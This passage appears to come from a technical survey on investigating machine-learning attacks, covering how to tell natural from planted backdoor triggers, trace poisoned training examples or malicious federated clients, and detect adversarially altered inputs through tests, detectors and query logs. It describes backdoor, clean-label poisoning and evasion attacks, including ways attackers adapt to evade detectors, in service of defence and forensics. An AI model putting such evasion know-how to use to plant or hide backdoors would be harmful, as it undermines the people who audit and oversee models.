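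Here $M$ is close to 1 for readings that need swapping and 0 for the others. EX-RAY does this twice. $M_1$ compares ordinary images of the two classes and so captures their natural difference. $M_2$ compares images of the original class with and without the trigger and so captures what the trigger adds. EX-RAY calls the trigger natural if the two sets overlap enough:

$$\sum_i \min(M_{1,i},M_{2,i}) > \beta\,\min\Bigl(\sum_i M_{1,i},\ \sum_i M_{2,i}\Bigr)$$

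As an invented example, suppose that $M_1$ contains 10 readings, $M_2$ contains 8, they share 6, and the threshold $\beta$ is 0.5. The overlap is 75% of the smaller set, which is above the threshold, so the trigger counts as natural. If the overlap is too small, EX-RAY also checks whether each set can replace the other. It clears a model only if all the triggers the scanner found in it are natural.

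The table shows how often ABS flagged TrojAI models with and without EX-RAY, counting only planted patches. The likelihood ratios follow from the counts Liu and colleagues report.

| Round | Method | Poisoned models flagged | Clean models flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ABS | 92% | 39% | 2.3 |
| 2 | ABS with EX-RAY | 72% | 3% | 21 |
| 3 | ABS | 93% | 41% | 2.3 |
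| 3 | ABS with EX-RAY | 79% | 9% | 8.7 |
| 4 | ABS | 96% | 70% | 1.4 |
| 4 | ABS with EX-RAY | 73% | 11% | 7.0 |

A flag from ABS alone was weak evidence, and in Round 4 it was nearly worthless. The teams had only 2 to 5 clean images per class or model, compared with 10 to 20 before, so a trigger could easily work on all of them by chance. EX-RAY made a flag far more informative but also cleared 15% to 23% of the poisoned models that ABS had caught. It also helped other scanners. Neural Cleanse, an earlier scanner, wrongly flagged 332 of the 552 clean models in Round 2 on its own and 73 with EX-RAY.

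Liu and colleagues had set ABS to be very sensitive for this comparison, so it produced many false alarms for EX-RAY to remove. They tuned the combined system for the competition itself, where they did not know which models had been attacked. Adding EX-RAY raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.89 in Round 2 and from 0.55 to 0.90 in Round 4. The supplement to the published version, *Complex Backdoor Detection* (2022), also reports 82.5% accuracy on WaNet's warping triggers.

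### Where EX-RAY fails

In one clean model, two signs were so alike that almost any small disturbance switched the model's output from one to the other. The trigger that ABS found looked like neither sign, so EX-RAY wrongly classified it as planted. EX-RAY made the opposite error on a poisoned model where the two signs differed mainly in border color, red or white. The planted trigger was a red polygon, and EX-RAY classified it as natural. An attacker who knew about EX-RAY could choose such a trigger on purpose.

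Liu and colleagues also tested an attack that trains the model to produce similar internal readings for images with the trigger and genuine images of the target class. With the attack at a high setting, EX-RAY could catch the poisoned model only by also wrongly flagging 13 of 20 clean models. The attack also lowered the poisoned model's accuracy on ordinary images to 82%, from 89% at the lowest setting.

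For biased data, EX-RAY's result may depend on which clean images the investigator uses. If she tests the horse classifier with photographs from the original collection, many of the horses have the tag. The tag is then part of the difference between horses and cars, so EX-RAY should classify it as natural. If she uses new photographs without tags, the tag is no longer part of that difference, and this accidental feature may look planted. Conversely, if an attacker has put a trigger on many training images of one class and she unknowingly uses those as her clean images, EX-RAY may misclassify the trigger as a natural feature.

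Repairing a model might provide another clue. Liu and colleagues retrained five clean and five poisoned models to ignore the triggers they had found, then searched again. The average planted trigger grew from 19 to 97 pixels, so a small one was no longer enough, while the average natural trigger grew only from 26 to 60. They present this as an early result, and ten models are too few to set a threshold for concluding that a model was attacked.

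### Why one source gives 40% and another 3%

Liu and colleagues write that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in Round 2 had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. In the final report, only 2 of the 72 clean models in Round 2, or 3%, were candidates. These figures don't contradict each other, because they count different things:

| | *EX-RAY* | Final report |
|---|---|---|
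| Models | 552 clean models from the training set | 72 clean models from the test set |
| Detectors | Apparently one scanner, with a setting that lets through many false alarms | Each team's best submission |
| What counts | That scanner flags the model | At least half of the teams misjudge the model |

The 40% figure appears to come from ABS, which flagged 218 of the 552 models, or 39.5%. A majority of the teams' best detectors can easily judge a model clean when one sensitive scanner flags it. Liu and colleagues also wrote that natural triggers made Round 2 difficult for most teams, but a count based on best submissions leaves out the teams' weaker attempts.

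Neither figure measures how common natural backdoors are, since a detector can flag a clean model for some other reason or miss a natural trigger. Tao and colleagues found natural backdoors in all 54 of their models because they searched for many forms of trigger and counted any that met their definition.

### Trying the trigger on other models

An investigator who has found a trigger can also try it on models that other people trained. Tao and colleagues searched for triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 models, then applied them to five others with different designs. Most still worked more than 70% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. They also trained three models on random 80% samples of the same data, and patches found on one worked on the others between 81% and 96% of the time. They concluded that the dataset is the main cause of natural backdoors. But any two of these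 samples share most of their images, so this experiment can't show whether a separately collected dataset would produce the same triggers.

Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026), in *Statistical Adversaries*, looked for patterns in ImageNet that were strongly linked to particular labels. They used statistical controls to remove links that could be due to chance, then tested the remaining patterns on trained models. The patterns changed the models' predictions in predictable ways, were more targeted than generic damage to an image, and worked across different model designs. This supports the view that datasets cause some natural backdoors, although changing predictions predictably is a weaker effect than sending nearly every image to one class.

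If a trigger found in one hospital's classifier also works on a model that another hospital trained on its own films, it probably has an accidental cause. The same is true of a gap between groups that appears in both hospitals' models. If the trigger fails on the other model, an attack becomes more likely, but perhaps only slightly, because natural triggers don't always transfer. Tao and colleagues found that triggers from one common type of network rarely worked on a vision transformer, a newer design.

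Models known to be clean can also show which signals are normal. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looked for triggers in the weights of language models fine-tuned from a shared base model. The raw signals from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78, so most of what a scan picked up had nothing to do with an attack. In all three test cases, the scan revealed the planted trigger only when the raw signal was measured against clean models. This comparison works only if the reference models are clean. If an attacker poisoned a public dataset that all of them were trained on, the trigger would work on every one and look natural.

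## Evidence in the training data

An investigator who has the training data can look for the examples that caused the wrong output. The hypothesis is that a few related examples cause most of the error if the data was poisoned, while many examples contribute to it if the data was biased. An attacker usually controls only a small part of the data, so each poisoned example needs a large effect on the model, and these examples tend to resemble each other because they are all meant to produce the same error. Bias usually comes from the way people gathered or labelled a whole collection, so thousands of examples may each contribute a little.

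The hypothesis describes a tendency, and the invented hospital case is an exception. Both of its histories contain the same 300 false labels, so responsibility is equally concentrated in both. An investigator needs a way to measure responsibility to find out how often the hypothesis holds in other cases.

### The influence of one example

The most direct measure is to take one example out, train the model again and see what changes. Let $\theta$ be the weights after training on all $n$ examples, and $\theta_{-i}$ the weights after training without example $i$. If the model put the input $x$ in class $\hat y$, the influence of example $i$ on that output is

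$$I(i) = L(x,\hat y;\theta_{-i}) - L(x,\hat y;\theta)$$

The loss $L$ uses the model's predicted class, $\hat y$, in place of the correct label. When $\hat y$ is wrong, a positive influence means that the example contributed to the error, because the model gives the wrong class a lower score without it. If the score for the wrong class is 0.62 with the example and 0.60 without it, the influence is $\log(0.62/0.60)$, or about 0.03.

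For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, leaving out one image at a time would take 50,000 training runs. Koh and Liang's influence function estimates the same quantity without retraining. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, give it as

$$I(i) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta L(x,\hat y;\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(x_i,y_i;\theta)$$

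The last factor describes how example $i$ pulls on the weights, and the first describes which changes in the weights would affect the disputed output. The Hessian, $H$, describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Its inverse converts the pull into a change in the weights, which is larger in directions where the loss is flatter. The influence is large if this change strongly affects the disputed output.

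The influence-function formula assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped and that training has reached the bottom. A deep network's loss isn't bowl-shaped, and training often stops short of a minimum. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) used influence functions to look for poisoned images in CIFAR-10. Precision (the share of flagged examples that are poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned examples that get flagged) were both below 69%. On ImageNet, the calculation timed out after 15 days on four graphics cards.

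Hammoudeh and Lowd found that influence estimators can also miss the training examples responsible for an output, even in an experiment designed to be unrealistically easy. They trained classifiers on 10,000 photographs of frogs and aeroplanes, plus 150 images of a handwritten zero labelled "airplane". A model trained without the zeros sorted handwritten digits into the two classes almost at random, while one trained with them classified every new zero as an aeroplane, so the 150 images were clearly responsible. Yet none of the four standard estimators consistently ranked the zeros among the five most influential examples, and influence functions ranked frogs highest.

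The trouble is that the formula multiplies by the example's own gradient, which shrinks as the model becomes confident about that example. The model learned the zeros so easily that their loss was often thousands of times smaller than that of the photographs, and the estimators treated them as unimportant. Triggers are also easy to learn, so poisoned examples can disappear from the rankings in the same way. Hammoudeh and Lowd correct for this by dividing each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. Their best estimator, GAS, compares directions at several checkpoints $t$ saved during training:

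$$\text{GAS}(i) = \sum_t \frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\cos\bigl(\nabla_\theta L(x_i,y_i;\theta_t),\ \nabla_\theta L(x,\hat y;\theta_t)\bigr)$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the step size and $b$ is the batch size. In the experiment with the zeros, dividing by length improved the estimators' scores by a factor of up to 25. But a developer who kept only the finished model can calculate only a rough version of GAS.

### Removing examples until the output changes

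Even exact influences can mislead when each training example is considered alone. In the hospital case, the model scores films of sick young women at about 200/500, or 0.4. Removing one falsely labeled film raises the score to 200/499, or 0.401. None of the 300 falsely labeled films seems to matter on its own, though together they cause the error.

The removal test deals with this by asking how many examples must go before the output changes:

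1. Rank the training examples by their estimated influence on the disputed output.
2. Remove the most influential ones and retrain the model.
3. If the output is still wrong, estimate the influences again and remove more.
4. When the output changes, count the examples removed.

Hammoudeh and Lowd use such a loop to disarm attacks. Their four attacks give an idea of how small the count can be:

| Attack | Clean and poisoned training examples | Poisoned share |
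|---|---|---|
| Reworded film reviews | 67,349 clean and 50 poisoned | 0.07% |
| Clean-label poisoning of photographs | 25,000 in total, 50 of them poisoned | 0.2% |
| A burst of noise in recordings of spoken digits | 3,000 clean and 300 poisoned, with 30 for each of ten classes | About 1% per class |
| Changed pixels or faint noise in photographs | 10,000 in total, 150 of them poisoned | 1.5% |

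They also ran a removal test without an attack. They chose test images that retrained models got wrong 10% to 20% of the time, removed growing shares of the most influential training images, and trained 20 new models after each removal. When they used GAS to rank the training images by influence, the error rate was still rising after they had removed 10% of them, or about 1,000. This fits the idea that ordinary outputs depend on many training images. But most models got these borderline images right, and errors caused by biased data may behave differently.

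Removing 101 of the falsely labelled films corrects the hospital's error, because it raises the score to 200/399, just above the threshold of 0.5. Those films make up 0.05% of the 200,000 training films, a smaller share than in any of the four attacks. The count is the same in both histories.

An unintentional error can have an even lower count. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that deep networks can learn rare cases from one or two examples, so one mistyped label on the only photograph of a rare bird could cause such an error. Some attacks, however, use thousands of examples. The count is more informative if the investigator also knows whether the removed examples belong together.

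### Tracing an error back to a group

Shan and colleagues search for the group directly. They start with one wrong output, the model and the full training set, and discard innocent examples until only the suspects are left:

1. For each training example, calculate how the weights in the model's last layer would start to move if the model were to forget it. "Forgetting" means giving every class the same score.
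2. Sort the examples into two clusters according to these movements.
3. Make a copy of the model forget one cluster, by training it to give equal scores there and correct answers on everything else.
4. Check the disputed input. If the copy is at least as sure of the wrong class as the original was, the cluster is innocent, so discard it.
5. Split the remaining examples again, and stop when no further cluster can go.

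Step 4 works because poisoned and clean examples push the model toward different predictions. Once the model forgets some clean examples, the poisoned ones make up a larger share of the rest, so its confidence in the wrong class should rise. In a patch attack on CIFAR-10, the average loss for the wrong class was 0.09 at first (a score of roughly 91%). It fell to 0.02 (roughly 98%) after the model forgot a clean cluster, and rose to 6.91 (roughly 0.1%) after it forgot a poisoned one.

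The method did very well against every attack tested:

| Attack | Dataset | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square as trigger | CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| Yellow square as trigger | ImageNet | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Computer-optimised trigger | VGGFace, photographs of 2,622 people | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Real spectacles as trigger | 762 photographs of faces | 99.5% | 97.1% |
| Bullseye Polytope (clean-label, one target photograph) | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 96.8% |
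| Bullseye Polytope | ImageNet | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Witches' Brew (clean-label, one target photograph) | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| Witches' Brew | ImageNet | 99.1% | 97.9% |
| Altered features of malicious software | EMBER, 600,000 files | 99.2% | 98.2% |

In the first row, about 5,000 images were poisoned. The method would flag about 4,970 images, about 25 of them clean. The poisoned examples it missed seem to have mattered little to the attack. When Shan and colleagues repeated the spectacles attack without those examples, its success rate fell by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they left out the same number at random.

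Shan and colleagues also tested their method on errors that poisoning had not caused. They reasoned that such an error depends on fine details of everything the model has learned, so forgetting any large part of the data should weaken it. The method therefore stops and reports that poisoning was not the cause if forgetting either of the first two clusters weakens the error. It correctly reported this for all 500 ordinary errors, 100 from each of five datasets, and for all 2,000 evasion attacks.

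This is better evidence than most detectors have, but no false alarms in 500 trials is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. At that rate, if 1 error in 1,000 is an attack and the method catches every attack, a flagged error would have only a 14% chance of being an attack. The 500 errors were also random mistakes from standard test sets, and errors caused by one strong shortcut would be a harder test. For example, if a model calls a car a horse because of a source tag, making the model forget the tagged horse photographs should remove the error, while making it forget most other photographs should not. The method would then probably trace the error to the tagged photographs and treat them as planted.

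Attackers who knew about the method had trouble evading it. When they moved their poisoned face photographs closer to the clean ones, the attack's success rate dropped to 28%, but the traceback's precision dropped only to 95.9%. A more worrying possibility is a false flag, Shan and colleagues' term for an error designed so that the traceback implicates an innocent supplier. They didn't test this, and they recommend that nobody assign blame without a reliable record of where the data came from and confirmation by a person. Their method also assumes that the attack came through the training data, so it doesn't cover direct edits to the model's weights.

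### Finding the target of an attack

Shan and colleagues need a suspicious output to start from. Hammoudeh and Lowd's method looks for one by checking which outputs depend on an unusual number of highly influential training examples. For each input under examination, they use GAS to estimate the influence $v_i$ of every training example and rescale the results:

$$\sigma_i = \frac{v_i - \text{median}(v)}{Q(v)}$$

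$Q$ measures how spread out the influences are, in a way that a few extreme values can't distort. The investigator chooses a number $\kappa$, and the method ranks the inputs by their $\kappa$-th largest $\sigma_i$. With $\kappa = 10$ and 25,000 training examples, this value would be about 3.4 if the influences followed a bell curve. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's plots, the influences on unattacked inputs came close to a bell curve. An attack with 50 very influential examples would push the value well above 3.4, but an attack with fewer than ten could go unnoticed.

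Hammoudeh and Lowd report the area under the precision-recall curve, so their results cannot be compared directly with the pair of figures from Shan and colleagues. When given the target, GAS and a version that treats each layer separately identified the poisoned examples almost perfectly for the speech and text attacks, and found most of them for the two attacks on photographs. In the best cases, the methods found every poisoned example without flagging a clean one.

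An investigator needs to distinguish targets from ordinary errors, but Hammoudeh and Lowd compare targets with non-targets, which include inputs the model gets right. An ordinary error could also depend on an unusual cluster of training examples, for instance because they all have the same wrong label. Some input will also rank first even if nobody attacked the model. The ranking's most useful feature may be its baseline, because an investigator can check whether the disputed error depends on a few training examples more than other outputs of the same class do, instead of guessing what concentration is normal.

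### Many contributors with private data

In federated learning, several parties, called clients, train one model without sharing their data. A central server sends out the current weights, each client trains on its own data and returns an update, and the server combines the updates. An investigator at the server can't read the training examples, but she may have stored the updates.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, trace errors through these updates with a method called FLForensics. It estimates how much each client $i$ lowered the model's loss for the wrong class $y$ on the disputed input $x$:

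$$s_i = -\sum_t \alpha_t\,\nabla L(x,y;w_t)^{\top} g_t^{(i)}$$

Here $w_t$ are the shared weights at a saved checkpoint, $g_t^{(i)}$ is the client's update and $\alpha_t$ is the step size. A malicious client should have a high score, but so may an honest client with many examples of class $y$, because its updates make the model more likely to predict that class for all kinds of inputs. For example, a hospital that treats mostly healthy people could be mistaken for an attacker training the model to answer "no finding".

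To separate the two, FLForensics calculates a second score, $s'_i$, for an input that the attacker didn't target, which can be random pixels. An honest client with many examples of the class also pushes this input towards the class, while a malicious client mainly pushes the disputed input. The method groups clients with similar pairs of scores, keeps the groups whose average $s_i$ is positive, and labels those with a low ratio of $s'_i$ to $s_i$ as malicious.

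Jia and colleagues tested three attacks on five datasets: CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST, MNIST handwritten digits, photographs of fruit, and tweets. A fifth of the clients were malicious. FLForensics correctly classified every client as malicious or honest in 11 of the 15 combinations of attack and dataset. In the other four, the lowest precision was 87% and the lowest recall was 87.5%, calculated from the error rates they report. Without the second score, the method labeled 10 of the 80 honest clients as malicious in many of the experiments.

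FLForensics assumes that an attack caused the error, and it can give badly wrong results if that isn't true. It labels a group as malicious if the group's ratio is no higher than the ratio for all suspect groups combined. The combined ratio is a weighted average of the groups' ratios, so at least one group is always at or below it. The method therefore labels someone as malicious whenever there are any suspects. In one experiment, the trigger was so small that it succeeded only 0.1% of the time, and FLForensics labeled 10 of the 80 honest clients as malicious and none of the 20 malicious ones.

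Jia and colleagues therefore propose a preliminary check. If $s'_i$ and $s_i$ are of similar size in every suspect group, the disputed input is not unusual and the error is probably ordinary. In a test on 50 attacked inputs and 50 ordinary errors, the check correctly classified 96% of the attacks and 98% of the ordinary errors. At those rates, flagging an input as an attack has a likelihood ratio of 0.96/0.02, or 48, which would raise the probability of an attack from 0.1% to 4.6%. The 2% comes from a single error out of 50, so the true ratio could easily be several times smaller or larger.

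A hospital with a faulty labelling program might fail this check without having attacked the model. Its updates would push films of sick young women towards "no finding" without doing the same to random pixels, and FLForensics identifies attackers by that pattern. Even a correct accusation identifies only the client that sent the updates, and somebody else may have broken into that client's computers.

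Jia and colleagues also adapted FLForensics to ordinary training, where one developer has all the data, and compared it with the method of Shan and colleagues. They used 20,431 CIFAR-10 images, with many more in some classes than in others, and put a trigger on 10% of them. The older method found all the poisoned images but also flagged 18.9% of the clean ones, for a precision of about 37%. FLForensics flagged 0.8% of the clean images, for a precision of about 93%. Jia and colleagues were testing a rival's method, and they chose one of the larger classes as the target, where they expected that method to struggle. Still, the older method's drop in precision from over 98% to 37% is worrying, because uneven sampling is an ordinary fault that investigators have to distinguish from an attack.

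### Clusters inside the model

Some methods look for poisoned examples without needing a wrong output. They use the model's internal representation, the list of numbers that a late layer computes for each input. A dog photograph and a cat photograph with a trigger may both have the label "dog", but their lists often differ because the model uses the dog's features to classify the first and the trigger to classify the second.

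Activation clustering takes all training examples with one label and divides their representations into two clusters. If one cluster is much smaller than the other and clearly separate from it, the method treats it as suspicious. Spectral signatures instead find the direction $v$ in which the representations $r_i$ vary most, and score each example by its distance from the average $\bar r$ along that direction:

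$$\text{score}_i = \bigl((r_i-\bar r)\cdot v\bigr)^2$$

Suppose that 950 of the 1,000 films with one label lie at 0 along this direction and 50 lie at 10. The average is 0.5, so each of the 950 films scores 0.25 and each of the 50 scores 90.25. The 50 films might carry a trigger, or they might come from a portable machine used for patients who are too ill to stand. If films from that machine look different and the model has learned to treat them differently, they form a cluster and get the same high scores as poisoned films would. The cluster is a reason to inspect the 50 films, but it doesn't show that anyone tampered with them.

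Some poisoned examples don't stand out either. Shan and colleagues found that spectral signatures had 95.3% precision for the yellow square on CIFAR-10, but only 43.2% for the real spectacles and 2.1% for the malware attack. According to earlier work they cite, activation clustering also failed against the last two attacks.

In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured such traces for ten backdoor attacks on four image datasets. Examples with simple patches or blended patterns separated clearly from clean ones in the model's internal representation. Attacks designed to avoid this separation left smaller traces there but worked less reliably. One worked 92% of the time on CIFAR-10 with 0.3% of the training data poisoned, and less than 1% of the time on two of the other datasets. Another attack modified the model and poisoned no training examples,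 so it left no evidence in the training data.

The results also depended on the type of model. Tajalli and colleagues ranked eight attacks by the size of their traces. The rankings for two convolutional networks, the older standard design for images, put about 24 of the 28 pairs of attacks in the same order. The ranking for a vision transformer matched one of these on only about 19 pairs, partly because some of the attacks worked less well on the transformer. Tajalli and colleagues also introduced a measure that examines each class separately, because overall cluster scores can mislead when a class is unusually small or breaks into several fragments. Both can happen in data that no one has tampered with.

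Starting from a known error may make such clusters more useful. In *PIFC-CLD*, Abomakhleb, Abd Jalil and colleagues look for clusters of training examples close to the misclassified input in the classifier's internal representation. They report 99% precision and 95% recall against the Bullseye Polytope attack on CIFAR-10. In tests by Shan and colleagues, two older methods that didn't use the misclassified input reached only about 35% precision against the same attack. But Bullseye Polytope places poisoned examples around its target, so a method that looks for close neighbours is well suited to detecting it. An ordinary error can also have close neighbours with the wrong label, and results on a single attack don't show how the method would treat those.

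### Twenty hospitals and one source

An investigator can also group the suspect examples by source. In the invented collection of 400 films from 20 hospitals, 100 films show disease but are labeled "no finding". If she checks the hospital column, she might find that all 20 films from one hospital have false labels, while the other 80 false labels are scattered across the remaining 19 hospitals.

If the 100 false labels had fallen at random on the 400 films, the chance that a given hospital's 20 films all received one would be

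$$\frac{100}{400}\times\frac{99}{399}\times\cdots\times\frac{81}{381} \approx 1.9\times 10^{-13}$$

or about 2 in 10 trillion. She picked out this hospital after seeing the data, and any of the 20 would have caught her eye, so the fairer figure is 20 times as large, or about 4 in a trillion.

That figure is still too small, because a film without disease can't have this particular false label. Disease is visible on only 200 of the 400 films. If the false labels fell at random on those 200, and this hospital's films all show disease, the chance becomes

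$$\frac{100}{200}\times\frac{99}{199}\times\cdots\times\frac{81}{181} \approx 3.3\times 10^{-7}$$

or about 3 in 10 million. Multiplying by 20 again gives at most 7 in a million. The more realistic assumption has made the result more than a million times as likely, but a random spread is still a very poor explanation. Something that affected this hospital in particular almost certainly produced its false labels.

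A saboteur could have changed every "finding" from this hospital to "no finding", but a labelling program that couldn't read the hospital's abbreviations would also have entered "no finding" for all 20 films. If each explanation makes 20 false labels out of 20 certain, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, however improbable the pattern would be by chance. That improbability is evidence that the false labels have a common source, but not evidence of whether they were deliberate.

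The concentration at one hospital may even count against sabotage. A saboteur who wanted to avoid notice would probably spread his changes over many hospitals, whereas a program that fails on one hospital's abbreviations need not fail elsewhere. If, to use invented figures, 1 in 10 saboteurs would concentrate on a single hospital and half of all faulty programs would fail at just one, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.5. Finding the concentration then divides the odds of sabotage relative to a faulty program by five.

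The investigator can also rerun the original labelling program on the hospital's written reports. If it enters "no finding" for all 20 films, the program is enough to explain the false labels. If it enters "finding", the labels probably changed after the program first ran. Signed data records, if the developers kept any, could show when the labels changed and whose account changed them.

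## Evidence in the input and the query log

Evasion changes only the input, so an investigator could check every label in the hospital's data, or trace the error back through the training examples, and still not find the attack. If someone altered the young woman's film after it left the scanner, the evidence is in the film and perhaps in the query log, which records the classifier's inputs and outputs.

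### Four tests on a suspect input

An investigator who suspects evasion has to consider two other explanations. The model may have learned the error from biased data, or the input may be innocent but unusual, like a film of a patient who kept her necklace on. The explanations predict different results:

| Test | Evasion | Biased training data | Innocent but unusual input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the input with the original capture | They differ, and the original gets the right class | They match | They match, apart from routine processing |
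| Classify it again after small, harmless changes | The class often changes | The class usually stays the same | The class may change if the score is near the threshold |
| Try independently trained models | Most get it right, unless the alteration also works on them | Models trained on data with the same bias get it wrong | Models disagree, or most get it wrong |
| Look for the error on similar, untouched inputs | The model gets them right | The error recurs | The error recurs only on inputs with the same oddity |

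Comparing the input with the original is the strongest test. If the scanner's copy scores 0.70 and the copy that reached the classifier scores 0.38, something between the two machines caused the error. It may not have been an attack, because hospitals routinely resize and compress films. The investigator can check by putting the scanner's copy through the same processing. If the result matches the classifier's copy exactly, and nobody could have edited the scanner's copy, nobody altered the film on the way. But this test can't reveal an alteration made before the capture, such as a sticker on a stop sign, because it is already in the original photograph.

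The harmless changes might be a one-pixel shift or a little noise. Attackers usually look for the smallest alteration that works, which tends to leave the input only just inside the wrong class. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Yudin, Reddy et al., 2024) cites earlier experiments in which altered inputs also produced more varied outputs than legitimate ones across several modified models. But a legitimate film that scores 0.49 would be just as easy to push over the threshold. An attacker who accepts a larger alteration can also produce a stable error. For instance, the overlays that Cerreta and Costa made for the image filter survived blurring and compression almost intact.

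How to interpret a second model's output on the same film depends on what that model was trained on. A model trained on the hospital's own films learned from the same 300 false labels and will probably miss the patient's pneumonia too. If a model from another hospital gets the film right, the first model's error could come from evasion or from labels that are wrong only at the first hospital. If the other hospital's model also gets it wrong, the film may be hard to classify, both hospitals' data may share a bias, or an attacker's alteration may work on both models.

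Testing similar inputs can separate some of these cases. The investigator could take films of other young women with pneumonia straight from the scanner and run them through the classifier. In the hospital case, many would score about 0.4, so the model would miss them even without an attack. Evasion isn't needed to explain the error, then, but it remains possible. An attacker might prefer patients whose scores are already close to the threshold, because their films need less alteration.

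If all four tests count against evasion, the investigator has to return to the training data and find out whether the false labels were accidental.

### Why detectors of altered inputs have a poor record

Investigators often have no original input to compare, so researchers have built detectors that examine the suspect input alone, or the model's internal response to it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* surveyed ten such detectors in 2017 and found that many missed altered inputs even when the attacker didn't know which detector was in use.

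These detectors usually look for a statistical property found in altered inputs but not in ordinary ones. But the property may come from the particular attacks the researchers tried, and an altered input may be misclassified without having it. An attacker who knows the detector can search for an alteration that both produces the wrong class and goes undetected.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a more general reason for doubt. He treats a detector as a classifier $f$ that may also reject an input. It is robust on an input $x$ with correct class $y$, up to a distance $\epsilon$, if

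$$f(x)=y \quad\text{and}\quad f(\hat x)\in\{y,\ \text{reject}\}\ \text{ whenever } d(x,\hat x)\le\epsilon$$

where $d$ measures the size of an alteration. So the detector must accept the clean input and classify it correctly, and it must never give a wrong class to an altered version within that distance. Tramèr shows how to turn any such detector into an ordinary classifier, which never rejects anything:

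1. Run the detector on the input $\hat x$. If it gives a class, return that class.
2. If it rejects $\hat x$, search for any input within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ that it accepts, and return the class of that input. If there is none, guess.

Suppose an attacker moves $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$, to $\hat x$. The search in step 2 always finds an input the detector accepts, because the clean input $x$ is within range and the detector accepts it. Any input it finds is at most $\epsilon/2$ from $\hat x$, and so at most $\epsilon$ from $x$. The detector never gives a wrong class within that distance of $x$, so the answer is right. A detector that is robust on 75% of inputs at distance $\epsilon$ therefore yields a classifier that is robust on at least 75% of inputs at distance $\epsilon/2$.

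The proof requires a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that two changes made together are never larger than the sum of their sizes. This excludes attacks that paste a patch onto an image, when measured by patch size, because a single patch covering two small patches in opposite corners would be larger than the two combined.

The theorem also doesn't prove that detection is impossible. It gives a recipe for a robust classifier, but step 2 requires searching all the inputs near $\hat x$, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time for a deep network. So a good detector could exist even if every fast classifier remained easy to fool. Tramèr doubts this because robust classifiers seem to be limited more by a shortage of training data than by computing power, and his recipe needs no extra data. He admits that nobody has settled the question.

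The theorem is useful in practice for checking claims about detectors. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors and found that the results for 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. One detector's results on CIFAR-10 implied a classifier that would be right on 75% of images under alterations of a certain size, while the best known classifier was right on 30%. Another detector was supposedly robust to alterations larger than the average distance between a handwritten digit and the nearest example of a different digit. Researchers had tested most of the 14 only against fixed attacks that weren't adapted to the detector. For systems whose robustness had been mathematically proved, the figures for detectors and classifiers agreed with the theorem to within about two percentage points.

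Tramèr also proves the reverse. Instead of testing an input with a few harmless changes, an investigator could in principle reject it if the classifier assigns a different class to any neighbour within $\epsilon/2$. With a robust enough classifier, this catches every successful alteration up to $\epsilon$, but it also rejects clean inputs near a boundary. The best CIFAR-10 classifier that Tramèr cites was right on about 79% of images when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4 steps out of 255. A detector built from it would cover changes of up to 8 steps, but it would reject or misclassify about 21% of clean images.

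### Detectors in 2026

Researchers now test detectors against better-informed attackers. *GraphRectify* (2026) notes that detectors that seem reliable against attackers who don't know about them can often be bypassed, so it uses attacks meant to fool both the classifier and the detector. In *USAD* (2026), the attacker has full access to both. In *GeoDetect* (2026), which covers models that process images and text, one simulated attacker knows the detector's scoring rule but not the exact batch of clean images it uses for comparison. This is progress, but these tests alone are limited evidence that a detector is reliable. Some of the detectors in Tramèr's survey had also been tested against informed attackers, but those attackers were probably too weak to show what a determined one could do.

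When attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its false-alarm rate is low. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets its threshold so that about 2% of clean images raise an alarm, then tests on equal numbers of clean and altered images. It also tests on datasets and attacks that the detector was not prepared for, which is closer to what an investigator faces. If such a detector caught 90% of attacks (an invented figure), about 98% of its alarms on an evenly split test set would be correct. If only 1 error in 1,000 were an attack, about 4% of its alarms would be correct, even assuming that ordinary errors raise no more alarms than other clean images do.

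Unlike a detector that runs all the time, an investigator can choose her test after the attack. Someone who altered a film last month couldn't have adapted it to a test he didn't expect. But she shouldn't keep trying tests until one raises an alarm, because false alarms add up. If ten independent tests each flag 5% of innocent inputs, an innocent input has a 40% chance of being flagged by at least one.

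### What a search leaves in the log

An attacker who can't see the model's weights usually has to find a working alteration by trial and error. Each attempt is a small variation on earlier ones, because the final input must still look like the original. The query log may therefore show hundreds of nearly identical images, which ordinary users seldom send.

Li, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *Blacklight*, built a detector around this difference. In an early version of *Blacklight* (2020), they had compared consecutive attack queries with random pairs of ImageNet photographs and found the attack queries 20 to 380 times closer together. Comparing every new image with millions of old ones would take too long, so Blacklight compares short fingerprints:

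1. Round each pixel value coarsely, so that tiny changes disappear.
2. Write the image out as one long row of numbers. Slide a window of 20 or 50 numbers along the row, one step at a time, and compute a hash of each window. A hash is a code that comes out the same for identical windows but can't feasibly be reversed. The operator mixes in a secret number so that outsiders can't predict it.
3. Keep 50 of the hashes, picked by numerical order, as the fingerprint.
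4. Flag the image if its fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with that of any earlier query.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, which gives 3,053 windows of length 20. Changing one number affects at most 20 of them, so a slightly altered image keeps most of its fingerprint.

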